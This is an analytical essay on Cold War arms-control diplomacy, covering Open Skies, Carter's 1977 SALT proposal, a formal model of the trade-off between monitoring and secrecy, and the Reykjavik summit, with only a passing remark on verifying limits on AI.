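A compromise that every agency can accept may limit very little. Aaron recalled that Democrats thought the two governments had "taken their defense plans and stapled them together" at Vladivostok. The equal ceiling that Congress wanted allowed the United States 424 more launchers than it planned to have.

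Even officials who used committees heavily chose when to consult. In a 1978 memorandum to Carter about SALT (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*), Brzezinski advised against involving the Joint Chiefs until the civilians had a clearer view of their own strategy. Leaders can also consult without publicity. In November 1977, during the talks, Vance and the chief negotiator, Paul Warnke, testified about them in closed Senate hearings. Such hearings would not stop every leak, but they weaken the claim that a leader must choose between secrecy and asking the people whose votes he will need.

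### Open Skies, 1955

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the leaders of Britain, France and the Soviet Union, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and then let each other photograph their territory from the air without limit. According to *Open Skies*, a study of the offer and its later revival, Eisenhower wanted to test whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament and, if they accepted, to use American aircraft to see what the Soviets were hiding.

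The idea came from a panel of outside experts that Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential adviser, had gathered at the Marine Corps base at Quantico in June. The State Department, which would normally prepare a summit proposal, had not developed this one. The panel's chairman, the economic historian Walt Rostow, later wrote a book about the episode, in which he describes friction between Rockefeller and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that made it harder for Eisenhower to launch the initiative. Soviet leaders had no chance to study the proposal beforehand.

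The Soviets refused within hours. At the buffet that evening, Eisenhower explained his idea to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, whose reaction was "100 percent negative," according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev said the flights would not help disarmament or security and would only let the intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had.

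That objection was to the substance. Moscow already knew a great deal about American forces from American newspapers, maps and congressional hearings, while Washington knew little about Soviet ones, so the United States would have gained more from equal rights to fly. Two more months of study would not have changed this.

Better preparation might have produced a different offer, however. In May, the Soviet Union had proposed posting inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. Diplomats could have asked through the usual channels whether combining ground posts with limited flights would interest both sides. Nobody knows whether Khrushchev would have accepted that. If Eisenhower mainly wanted to show the world that the Soviet government was hiding something, the refusal served his purpose, and that gives other governments a reason to suspect that a dramatic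 offer is propaganda.

### Carter's deep cuts, 1977

Carter took office wanting far lower weapons limits than Ford had accepted. On 24 January 1977 he ordered a review of the SALT negotiations (Digital Library of Georgia, 1977), and study groups passed options up to a cabinet-level committee. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, and Aaron pressed for a deep cut in the Soviet Union's heavy missiles, which they feared could destroy American missiles in their silos. Carter accepted their plan on 12 March. By then the agencies had been working on it for weeks, and Carter later claimed the unanimous support of key members of Congress and the Joint Chiefs.

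According to Aaron, someone at the 12 March meeting suggested previewing the proposal for Ambassador Dobrynin, but Vance and Carter preferred to present it first in Moscow. Aaron thought this a mistake and suspected that others did too, but they let it pass because Vance was the secretary of state and Carter was the president. This is close to what Janis described, and it happened within the official process. That process also had no independent custodian of the kind George wanted. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, did not consider himself an expert on arms control and relied heavily on Aaron, one of the plan's two main advocates.

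The proposal that Vance gave Gromyko on 28 March would have changed the Vladivostok limits a great deal, and SALT II ended up closer to the old figures than to Carter's:

| | Vladivostok, 1974 | Carter's proposal, March 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,250 (after a first stage at 2,400) |
| Launchers for MIRVed missiles | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200 |
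| Launchers for land-based MIRVed missiles | no separate limit | 550 | 820 |
| Soviet heavy missiles | no cut from about 308 | 150 | 308 |

Carter also wanted to ban new and mobile intercontinental missiles, limit test flights of existing ones to six a year, and ban cruise missiles with a range above 2,500 kilometres. Vance also brought a simpler alternative, which was to sign the Vladivostok terms and leave cruise missiles and the Backfire, a disputed Soviet bomber, for later. Brezhnev rejected the American proposals on the evening of 30 March. In a memoir quoted in the State Department's *January–May 1977*, Vance wrote that he had expected objections and perhaps a counterproposal after a day's study, and that the finality of the answer angered him.

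American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* gives the common explanation that Vance surprised Moscow with cuts so radical they seemed to repudiate an accord on which Brezhnev had staked his prestige. Gromyko did ask Vance whether the next administration would throw away whatever this one agreed to, and he warned against reductions "designed for outward effect".

But the surprise was smaller than this account suggests. Brezhnev had objected in February, after Carter wrote to him about deeper cuts. On 21 March, despite the decision Aaron remembered, Vance outlined the plan to Ambassador Dobrynin, including the overall ceilings and the figure of 150 heavy missiles. Dobrynin replied that neither American option gave a real basis for agreement, according to his own record, *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (1977). Malcolm Toon, the new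 American ambassador in Moscow, had also told Vance "This bird won't fly" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2011). Like George Kennan's report from Riga in 1933, these warnings had no effect even though they reached the right people. A preview before 12 March would have been more useful, because Carter had not yet chosen his proposal.

Carter also did not announce the detailed terms before the talks, although he had spoken publicly about wanting deep cuts. He described the main terms to reporters on 30 March, after Brezhnev's refusal (*SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, 1977). Publicity then also did some damage. When Vance and Gromyko met again in May, Gromyko complained that Washington had commented on the talks with "lightning speed" and forced Moscow to respond, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

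The terms themselves gave Brezhnev reason to refuse. The United States had about 2,150 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union about 2,550, judging from the figures in Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*. A ceiling of 2,000 would have required the Americans to cut about 150 and the Soviets about 550. The limit of 550 on land-based MIRVed missiles equaled the number the United States already had. Only the Soviet Union had modern heavy missiles to give up. In return, the United States would abandon the M-X, a large missile it had not yet built.

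Carter guessed on 30 March that the Soviets "simply need more time to consider it". Seven weeks later, at the Geneva meeting in May, Gromyko still called the American positions lopsided. Months after that, in *Memorandum From Vice President Mondale to President Carter*, Mondale was weighing ways around the same Soviet objection to a separate limit on heavy missiles. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that a surprised government will accept an offer once it has studied it. It gives more support to consulting the other side early to learn what it will refuse.

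It is hard to say how long the episode delayed SALT II. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 18 June 1979, almost 27 months after the Moscow talks. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Carter had given up an achievable agreement to pursue an ideal one. But Ford and Brezhnev had already failed for two years to turn the Vladivostok accord into a treaty, and in Moscow Brezhnev also refused the version that postponed the hardest questions. Vance and Gromyko had agreed on a new structure for the talks by the end of May, so the direct delay may have been only a couple of months. Even a short delay mattered, though, because the Senate had not voted on SALT II when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and Carter then asked it to put the treaty aside.

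Moscow eventually accepted much of what it had rejected in these two cases. The START treaty of 1991 limited heavy missiles to 154 on each side, and in 1992 Russia signed a treaty on observation flights with the United States and other countries. Both treaties followed long official negotiations, but also Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and the end of the Cold War.

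## The view that interests and monitoring matter more than procedure

Some people think it makes little difference whether a committee or a back channel negotiates an arms-control agreement. In their view, two governments reach a verifiable agreement when both gain from it and can check it without exposing themselves to attack. They can point to the contrast between two Soviet decisions. Nikita Khrushchev refused in 1955 to let American aircraft photograph Soviet territory. Four years later his government signed the Antarctic Treaty, which allowed inspections on a continent where it had no important military secrets.

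Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, formally model the part of this view that concerns monitoring. They ask why states rarely make arms-control deals when an arms race costs both sides money that a deal would save. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. They attribute the rarity of deals to the transparency–security trade-off, since inspectors also see things that would help an enemy. They do not discuss back channels or surprise offers, but in their model a deal is possible whenever it leaves both states better off and neither gains by breaking it, regardless of who makes the offers.

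### How the model works

Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide between them. B can arm, and A can watch. (The results are similar when both can do both.) Each round has four steps:

1. A either acts against B, for example by going to war or building weapons of its own, or offers a division of the disputed issues.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it leads to conflict.
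3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to try to arm. An attempt costs k and works with probability λ.
4. If the attempt works, A sees the new weapons and has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open.

Under a deal, B does not arm, and A rewards it with better offers. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. B will keep to the deal only if

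δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − P)

Here S is the two states' combined gain from the deal compared with its collapse, W is B's payoff once it has armed, and P is B's payoff if A catches and punishes it. δ is the value today of a point received next round. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that B will lose that reward if it cheats. The right-hand side is what B expects to gain by cheating. The inequality sets a minimum for τ.

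A second condition limits how much inspections can reveal. The more A learns from them, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. If it learns too much, it will prefer to break the deal and use the information. B can foresee this and will refuse inspections that reveal that much.

An example with invented numbers and no discounting shows how the two limits work. The disputed issues are worth 100 points in total. Without a deal, an arms race leaves state A with 50 points and state B with 40. If B arms successfully, it gets 80. An attempt takes 4 points from B and has a 20 per cent chance of working.

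- Cheating gives B a 20 per cent chance of gaining 40 points, which is worth 8, or 4 after the cost. The deal saves the 10 points that the arms race would waste, and A can offer B all of them. If A detects 25 per cent of failed attempts, B loses this reward 40 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), an expected loss of 4. A therefore needs a detection rate of at least 25 per cent.
- B can also shut the inspectors out and then try to arm, which is worth 44 points to it (−4 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40). The deal must give B at least that much, so A can keep no more than 56. If inspections would let A win more than 56 in a conflict, the deal fails.

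| A's access | Failed attempts A detects | A's payoff from conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 50 | B cheats |
| Inspectors at the gates of one factory | 50% | 52 | The deal holds |
| Inspectors anywhere, at any time | 90% | 62 | A would exploit what it learns |

The required detection rate rises a little when inspections weaken B, but not enough to change these results. If the factory stood beside B's military headquarters, however, inspectors at its gates would raise A's payoff to 60. None of the three arrangements would then work, although both states would still be better off with a deal.

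In Coe and Vaynman's model, distrust alone cannot prevent an agreement. If inspections revealed only cheating, some deal would always be possible, however strongly one side was tempted to cheat.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

For their first case, Coe and Vaynman use Gregory Koblentz's research on Saddam Hussein and the weapons inspectors who went to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American intelligence could not check Iraq's disarmament from outside. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Inspectors with enough access could have established whether Iraq had disarmed, but the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding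 the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam, so an inspector who questioned its staff about weapons might learn how to get past his bodyguards. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved this office, one of his palaces or a similar site.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction of inspections as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse full inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the American government wanted Saddam gone and might have invaded even with proof that he had disarmed.

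Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not armies or air forces. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919 with some success, but this was a limited precedent because Germany had lost the war and could not refuse. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain resisted them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

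The online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* compares a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers with SALT I, which succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman write that the freeze required inspections, which Moscow rejected and many American officials privately did not want. By 1972 satellites could reliably count missile silos and submarines, so negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. But the missile balance had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States, so it had reason to refuse even if monitoring had been easy.

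The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a better test, because satellites could not keep track of missiles that moved on mobile launchers, often at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time, and the talks failed. Both governments accepted much narrower access for inspectors in the 1987 INF Treaty.

### Dual-use technology

Coe and Vaynman expect a limit to need closer monitoring when the technology also has civilian uses, because cheating can then pass for ordinary business. But two separate features of the technology matter: how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access to catch a violation if military and civilian versions look alike. The same access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement, including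 commercial ones, if the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites can count them | Warships and tanks: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors can go |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel plants: states have accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since the 1970s, satellites: almost no verified limits |

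The same nuclear plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But these plants are usually separate from the rest of a country's armed forces, so an inspector there learns little about its tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, they worried about Soviet industrial espionage in their nuclear industry, not about wider military secrets. Coe and Vaynman see a similar distinction in the nuclear deal with Iran, which allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

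A technology's place in the table can also change. In 1962 American analysts noted that the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flight and long-range missiles. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were larger and had a different design, so analysts could tell the two programmes apart. This probably helped SALT I, as did better satellites.

Spacecraft became harder to limit over the same years. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information inspectors would gain might create an unacceptable risk. The two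 governments never agreed on a treaty. Limits on AI software would probably also be hard to verify and risky to let inspectors check, which is one reason proposals for monitoring AI tend to focus on chips.

### Agreements without oversight

If states can sometimes rely on their own satellites or spies, many agreements should do without inspectors. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, looked for oversight in 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. They took them from the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, a collection at Uppsala University, and sorted them into four levels:

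- an independent body has access and checks compliance;
- states report on themselves, and nobody checks the reports;
- the parties can raise concerns but have no binding way to settle them;
- there is no oversight at all.

Agreements with no oversight were the largest group, at nearly 40 per cent. Wan and colleagues call this lack of oversight "a political choice—and a fragile one". In some cases, though, the parties may have sensibly left it out because they could already see what they needed to, as with the battleships of the Washington Naval Treaty.

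It is unclear how many of the agreements were like that, because Wan and colleagues do not say how they coded national technical means. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify*, which scores the strength of verification in 31 agreements from the same database, includes provisions on national technical means among its six measures. Wan and colleagues also define their top level by the presence of an independent body, but they name the INF and START treaties as examples, and under those treaties American and Soviet inspectors checked each other. Their article came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so the 40 per cent is best read as a first estimate, and it does not measure how often the parties broke the agreements that had no oversight.

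They found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and suggest that verification requires mutual trust. Egel and Vaynman (2021) disagree in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. Washington negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was still violating earlier agreements. In their view, a government needs some reason to think the other side also benefits, which is different from trusting it to comply.

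### What the record leaves out

The 128 agreements are only those that governments concluded. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, compiled a dataset of agreements proposed since 1945, whether or not anyone signed them, so it includes some failures. But it could still miss an idea that two envoys discussed in private and then dropped, because nobody else may have heard of it.

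Leaders also choose when to negotiate secretly, and they are more likely to do so when the ordinary process looks hopeless. Suppose there are 100 negotiations, half of them hard and half easy, and secrecy adds ten percentage points to the chance of success in both kinds. These numbers are invented:

| | Hard cases | Easy cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret talks | 16 of 40 succeed (40%) | 9 of 10 succeed (90%) | 25 of 50 succeed (50%) |
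| Ordinary talks | 3 of 10 succeed (30%) | 32 of 40 succeed (80%) | 35 of 50 succeed (70%) |

Secrecy helps in both kinds of case, but secret talks look worse overall because leaders mostly used them for the hard cases. If 20 of the 25 failed secret talks never become public, historians will count 25 successes in 30 attempts, or 83 per cent, and secrecy will look more effective than it is.

Arms control offers far fewer than 100 comparable cases. Coe and Vaynman study only three settings, though these account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it. Officials who want a treaty have a reason to call its inspections safe, so this measure is hard to separate from the outcome of the negotiations. Coe and Vaynman also had much less access to internal Soviet discussions than to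 American ones.

A government can mislead even with a public offer. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame. Success rates are therefore weak evidence of what secrecy does. It is more informative to examine who drafted a particular clause, what they knew, and whether someone outside the negotiations could have corrected it.

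### Finding a level of monitoring that works

In the model, both states know everything except whether B is secretly trying to arm. They know what inspectors would see and how much an enemy could gain from it. Real governments have to find this out, and whether they do may depend on how they negotiate. In the Iraqi case, Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States was largely unaware of how much inspections threatened Saddam. A private channel might have helped, though Saddam would have had to explain his weak points to a government that was trying to remove him.

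The INF negotiators found a workable level of inspection. The Soviet Union built the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, in the same factory as the SS-25, which it would allow. The two looked alike from outside, and an inspector who opened every missile canister would have learned far too much about the SS-25. In late 1983, after the first round of talks had broken off, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor a factory's exits. Sandia built a full-scale site to test the equipment. The two missiles' second stages differed in size, and American specialists eventually settled on an X-ray sensor that could measure the second stage through the closed canister.

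Consultation in Washington also exposed a flaw in the original American proposal for inspections at any time and place, which would have given Soviet inspectors the same rights in the United States. Officials nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. More seriously, the inspectors could have studied American stealth technology and radar, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

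The Soviet government changed its mind about inspections differently. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, argued that inspections of conventional forces would reveal how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political members outvoted him. They came to believe that the armed forces were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. That autumn Gorbachev's advisers began preparing inspection proposals for the missile talks. The military could object but had no veto, and requiring its approval might have blocked the treaty.

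*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article on new monitoring technology, explains why such details take expert work on both sides. An instrument must collect only the information the parties agreed on, and the inspected state must be able to confirm this. American experts had to explain the X-ray sensor to their Soviet counterparts, who later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed. Two leaders using a back channel are unlikely to settle such a question by themselves.

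Joint experiments played a similar role in the treaties on underground nuclear tests that the Senate held up until 1990. Egel and Vaynman note that these experiments changed both governments' view of what their measuring instruments could do.

People who think procedure matters little can reply that governments paid for the sensor and the experiments because they already wanted an agreement, and that no way of negotiating in 1964 would have produced the satellites of 1972. This is a good reply where no level of monitoring could satisfy both sides. It is weaker where such a level exists but nobody has found it, because a treaty then depends on someone with the right knowledge having the time to look for it and a say in the text.

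## Can surprise win terms that consultation would have blocked?

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Hofdi House in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and left without an agreement. Fourteen months later they signed the INF Treaty, and Gorbachev had conceded many of its terms at Reykjavik, so defenders of surprise can count the meeting as a success. Critics can point to its last afternoon, when the two men discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years. Declassified papers from both governments show fairly well which terms their staffs had prepared.

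### What the two sides expected

*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) collects the papers each government wrote before the Reykjavik summit. Gorbachev had asked on 15 September for a quick meeting in Iceland or London, and American officials assumed he wanted to prepare for a later summit in the United States. The National Security Council's Soviet specialist thought Reagan would have to "smoke" Gorbachev out. In its briefing book, the State Department suggested that the most the Americans could hope for on long-range weapons was a warhead ceiling between their figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, administration officials expected a handshake on the framework of a medium-range missile agreement.

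Gorbachev was planning something much larger. On 4 October he told his advisers to draft a position with "breakthrough potential", and the Politburo went through it on 8 October. Some of the groundwork dated from the spring of 1985, when Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, set a few officers to work on a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), very few people knew of the plan until the end of 1985, and its drafters doubted that Washington would accept it. Gorbachev's biographer Andrei Grachev thinks that by adopting the plan he "trapped" his own military into supporting deep cuts. Like Charles Evans Hughes in 1921, the Soviet leadership prepared its offer in a small group and then surprised the other side with it.

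George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later denied that the Americans had been unprepared. In *What Really Happened at Reykjavik*, a chapter of his memoirs, he says the delegation had a black book of agreed positions "on every conceivable proposal". Rozanne Ridgway, the assistant secretary for Europe, also remembered the book in an oral history interview published by ADST. But a one-page State Department paper, "Lessons of Reykjavik", probably written on the last day, gives a different impression. Blanton and Savranskaya, in *Reykjavik*, quote its comment on "how poor we are at guessing what the Soviets will do". Officials had expected Gorbachev to concentrate on medium-range missiles, avoid long-range ones and press for a nuclear test ban.

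Both accounts can be true, because a government can have a position on a subject it does not expect the other side to raise. Ridgway recalled that when Gorbachev presented a comprehensive package, the Americans found their own in the notebook and presented that. But Shultz's claim is too broad even by his own account. The summit failed over missile defence, and he writes that the two governments had worked on this issue least because supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, had fiercely resisted discussing it with Moscow.

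### Gorbachev's package

The leaders began at 10:40 on Saturday morning, and Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, joined them at 11:30, according to the State Department. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records what Gorbachev then proposed:

- The two countries would halve their long-range nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union would make substantial cuts in the heavy missiles that most worried Washington.
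- They would remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe. Moscow would stop asking to count British and French weapons, leave its missiles in Asia for later talks, and freeze missiles with ranges below 1,000 kilometres.
- Neither would leave the ABM Treaty for at least ten years, and both would keep tests of space weapons inside laboratories.
- They would start negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests.
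- Each would accept any verification the agreements needed, including on-site inspection.

Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, called this the best Soviet proposal in twenty-five years. His colleague Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, pointed out that the Soviet Union could move its mobile missiles to Asia and later bring them back. Shultz noticed that the Soviet Union had about 120 of the shorter-range missiles and the United States had none, so a freeze would have made the Soviet advantage permanent.

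That afternoon Reagan defended SDI and offered to share the results. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share its milk-processing factories. They left the details of the weapons cuts to a group of experts, who would meet at eight that evening.

### The figures agreed overnight

Akhromeyev led the Soviet experts and Nitze the Americans. They had to decide what a 50 per cent cut meant. Akhromeyev started from Gorbachev's proposal to halve each category of weapon. In a hypothetical case where the Soviet Union had 1,400 land-based missiles and the United States 1,000, halving both would leave the Soviet Union ahead, 700 to 500. Nitze wanted the two countries to finish with equal totals.

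Edward Rowny, who had campaigned against SALT II, objected to any flexibility. Nitze woke Shultz at two in the morning to ask for guidance. Shultz replied that Nitze was in charge and that the group was not "a meeting in which everybody has a veto". Defenders of closed talks recommend roughly this approach, although representatives of the agencies concerned were in the room.

By morning the experts had agreed on ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles for each country. They also agreed that a bomber carrying only gravity bombs and short-range attack missiles would count as one warhead, even if it carried twelve bombs. This rule helped the United States, which had more bombers, but Shultz argued that a gravity bomb was in no way comparable to a missile warhead.

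Savranskaya and Blanton are less impressed with the overnight talks. They conclude from the Soviet transcript that Nitze's team practically ignored Gorbachev's new ideas and negotiated from American proposals of the previous January. That criticism may be fair, but the use of earlier proposals also helps explain why the figures lasted, since the experts were bargaining over terms they had studied for months. *Reykjavik Summit*, Sokov's essay on the meeting's legacy, lists both ceilings among the results that later went into the 1991 START treaty. Even so, negotiators did not settle the limit of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles until December 1987, or the counting rule for bombers with cruise missiles until 1990.

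Who attended also mattered. The American delegation included a general, John Moellering, but nobody with Akhromeyev's rank or authority. The CIA had reported that Soviet commanders opposed Gorbachev's opening to Washington, yet Akhromeyev was more flexible than the Soviet diplomats.

### The bargain on medium-range missiles

On Sunday morning Reagan suggested that each country keep 100 medium-range warheads in Europe and another 100 elsewhere. Gorbachev did not want what he called an interim solution. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he argued for some time that missiles in Asia had nothing to do with Europe, and then offered to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe and keep 100 Soviet warheads in Asia. Reagan agreed to the offer, which allowed the United States to keep 100 warheads on its own territory.

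Shultz whispered to Reagan that the Soviet offer was better than what they had been willing to accept before the summit. It would cut Soviet warheads on intermediate-range missiles from more than 1,400 to 100. American agencies had argued about these missiles since 1981, so Reagan and Shultz could judge an unexpected offer almost at once.

Gorbachev asked when the Americans would start making concessions of their own. He said his proposals were a package, so nothing the two sides had settled would count unless Reagan also accepted the limits on missile defence. Reagan rejected the link. The leaders nearly went home at lunchtime, but agreed to meet once more that afternoon.

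### The draft written over lunch

While Shultz and Shevardnadze looked for a way forward, Robert Linhard, an air force colonel on the National Security Council staff, wrote a new proposal at the table. The other Americans read it and nodded. Shultz then read it to Shevardnadze, warning that he had not discussed it with the president. Under the proposal, the two countries would halve their strategic arsenals in five years and eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles in the next five. They would observe the ABM Treaty for those ten years, after which either could deploy missile defences.

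Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, had suggested abolishing ballistic missiles before the draft was written, and Reagan had mentioned the idea in a July letter to Gorbachev. The Joint Chiefs had not objected then, apparently because they did not take it seriously.

In the last session, Gorbachev read a counterproposal with the same two five-year stages as the American text, according to the American minutes in the State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986). It would eliminate all "strategic offensive arms", including bombers, whereas the American text would eliminate only ballistic missiles. The United States was much stronger in bombers, and Sokov writes that the Soviet military found the American version completely unacceptable.

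Reagan does not seem to have understood the difference. When Gorbachev asked about it, Reagan said he had received a message that the Soviets were mainly interested in ballistic missiles. He suggested adding the word "strategic" to the American text and soon afterwards suggested taking it out. Then he said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan proposed that the negotiators in Geneva draft the agreement.

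Shultz's memoir leaves out his own remark but records that he told Reagan afterwards the two governments were "nowhere near agreement" on strategic arms versus ballistic missiles. The leaders had apparently agreed on abolition in principle without settling what to abolish first.

Checking it would have been even harder. Verification comes up once in these minutes, when Reagan says he assumes it would ensure that neither country had ballistic missiles after ten years. Nobody explains how inspectors would find a hidden stock of bombs or artillery shells.

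### The dispute over laboratories

The session broke down over what SDI researchers could do during those ten years. Gorbachev wanted to keep all testing of space components inside laboratories. Reagan wanted to permit any research, development and testing that complied with the ABM Treaty. But the two governments disagreed about what the treaty allowed, and so did American officials among themselves.

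Reagan proposed postponing the question until Gorbachev came to Washington. Gorbachev refused because he would not accept the package without that limit. Reagan called it "a question of one word", and Gorbachev said it was a question of principle. Neither changed his position, and they left at 6:50.

The gap between the two sides on SDI testing at Reykjavik may have been smaller than it looked. On 30 October, after the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that he could accept tests in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. Soviet scientists had already advised him that SDI probably would not work and would be cheap to counter. If experts from the two countries had spent the summer discussing which tests mattered, the leaders might have had a compromise to consider. Instead, each had to defend a public commitment with only a one-hour break to consult advisers.

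| Term | Preparation before the summit | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery vehicles | Agreement in 1985 to seek a 50 per cent cut; long negotiations in Geneva | Became part of START in 1991 |
| No medium-range missiles in Europe, 100 warheads each elsewhere | American proposal for zero in 1981; five years of argument | Became the INF Treaty, with zero everywhere |
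| Staying in the ABM Treaty for ten years | Letters and talks since the summer; Moscow had first asked for 15 to 20 years and Reagan offered seven and a half | No agreement |
| Testing space weapons only in laboratories | Soviet position prepared; little discussion between the governments | Ended the summit; Gorbachev relaxed it within three weeks |
| No ballistic missiles by 1996 | Mentioned in a letter in July; text written over lunch | The United States withdrew the offer in November |
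| No nuclear weapons by 1996 | A Soviet plan for the year 2000; American option papers on how to respond | Missing from Reagan's follow-up directive |

Sokov points out that nobody, not even the military advisers, asked whether so many weapons could be destroyed in ten years. Under START, the two countries later took seven years to get down to 6,000 warheads each, a cut of less than half, so they would almost certainly have missed the 1996 deadline for eliminating everything.

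### The allies and the Joint Chiefs

Before Reykjavik, Reagan knew that most of his allies disliked the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons. In February 1986, after Gorbachev published his plan, Nitze had consulted the European governments and Rowny the Asian ones, and both got mostly negative answers. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was strongly opposed, though Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, supported the goal. Administration officials had also warned in their own papers that replacing nuclear weapons with conventional ones would be expensive. Reagan went ahead at Reykjavik despite these objections.

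Thatcher wrote that hearing how far the Americans had gone was like "an earthquake beneath my feet". The Foreign Office was calmer at first. The NonPro Archive's *Pages 233-235 from FCO 82-1724* (2023) summarises a British paper that suggested waiting for Shultz's briefing and emphasised alliance unity. Shultz says the NATO foreign ministers reacted well when he briefed them, but by then the deal had failed and they could welcome the Soviet concessions without giving anything up. Ridgway remembered European governments suddenly becoming "great proponents of nuclear weapons".

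In Washington, Admiral William Crowe told Reagan that the Joint Chiefs were alarmed at the idea of giving up ballistic missiles. On 3 November Reagan signed a directive on how to follow up the summit. It kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but did not mention that he and Shultz had welcomed the abolition of all nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs promptly objected that even the narrower goal would require large increases in conventional military spending. Blanton and Savranskaya write that when Shultz met Shevardnadze in Vienna on 5 November, the Americans withdrew the ballistic missile offer and declined to discuss Gorbachev's new position on testing.

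Thomas Graham, a lawyer at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that officials in both capitals would have immediately sabotaged a far-reaching agreement. Events in the three weeks after the summit support his view, at least on the American side. Surprise let Reagan discuss terms that his military and most of his allies opposed, but it could not secure the cooperation he would have needed from them for ten years.

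### From Reykjavik to the INF Treaty

The medium-range bargain survived, but its link to missile defence held up the talks for several months, until Gorbachev dropped the link in the spring of 1987. Japan had complained that Soviet missiles could stay in Asia, and the Soviet government later agreed to remove those too. A complete ban was also easier to verify than a limit of 100 warheads, because a satellite photograph of even one missile would be evidence of a violation.

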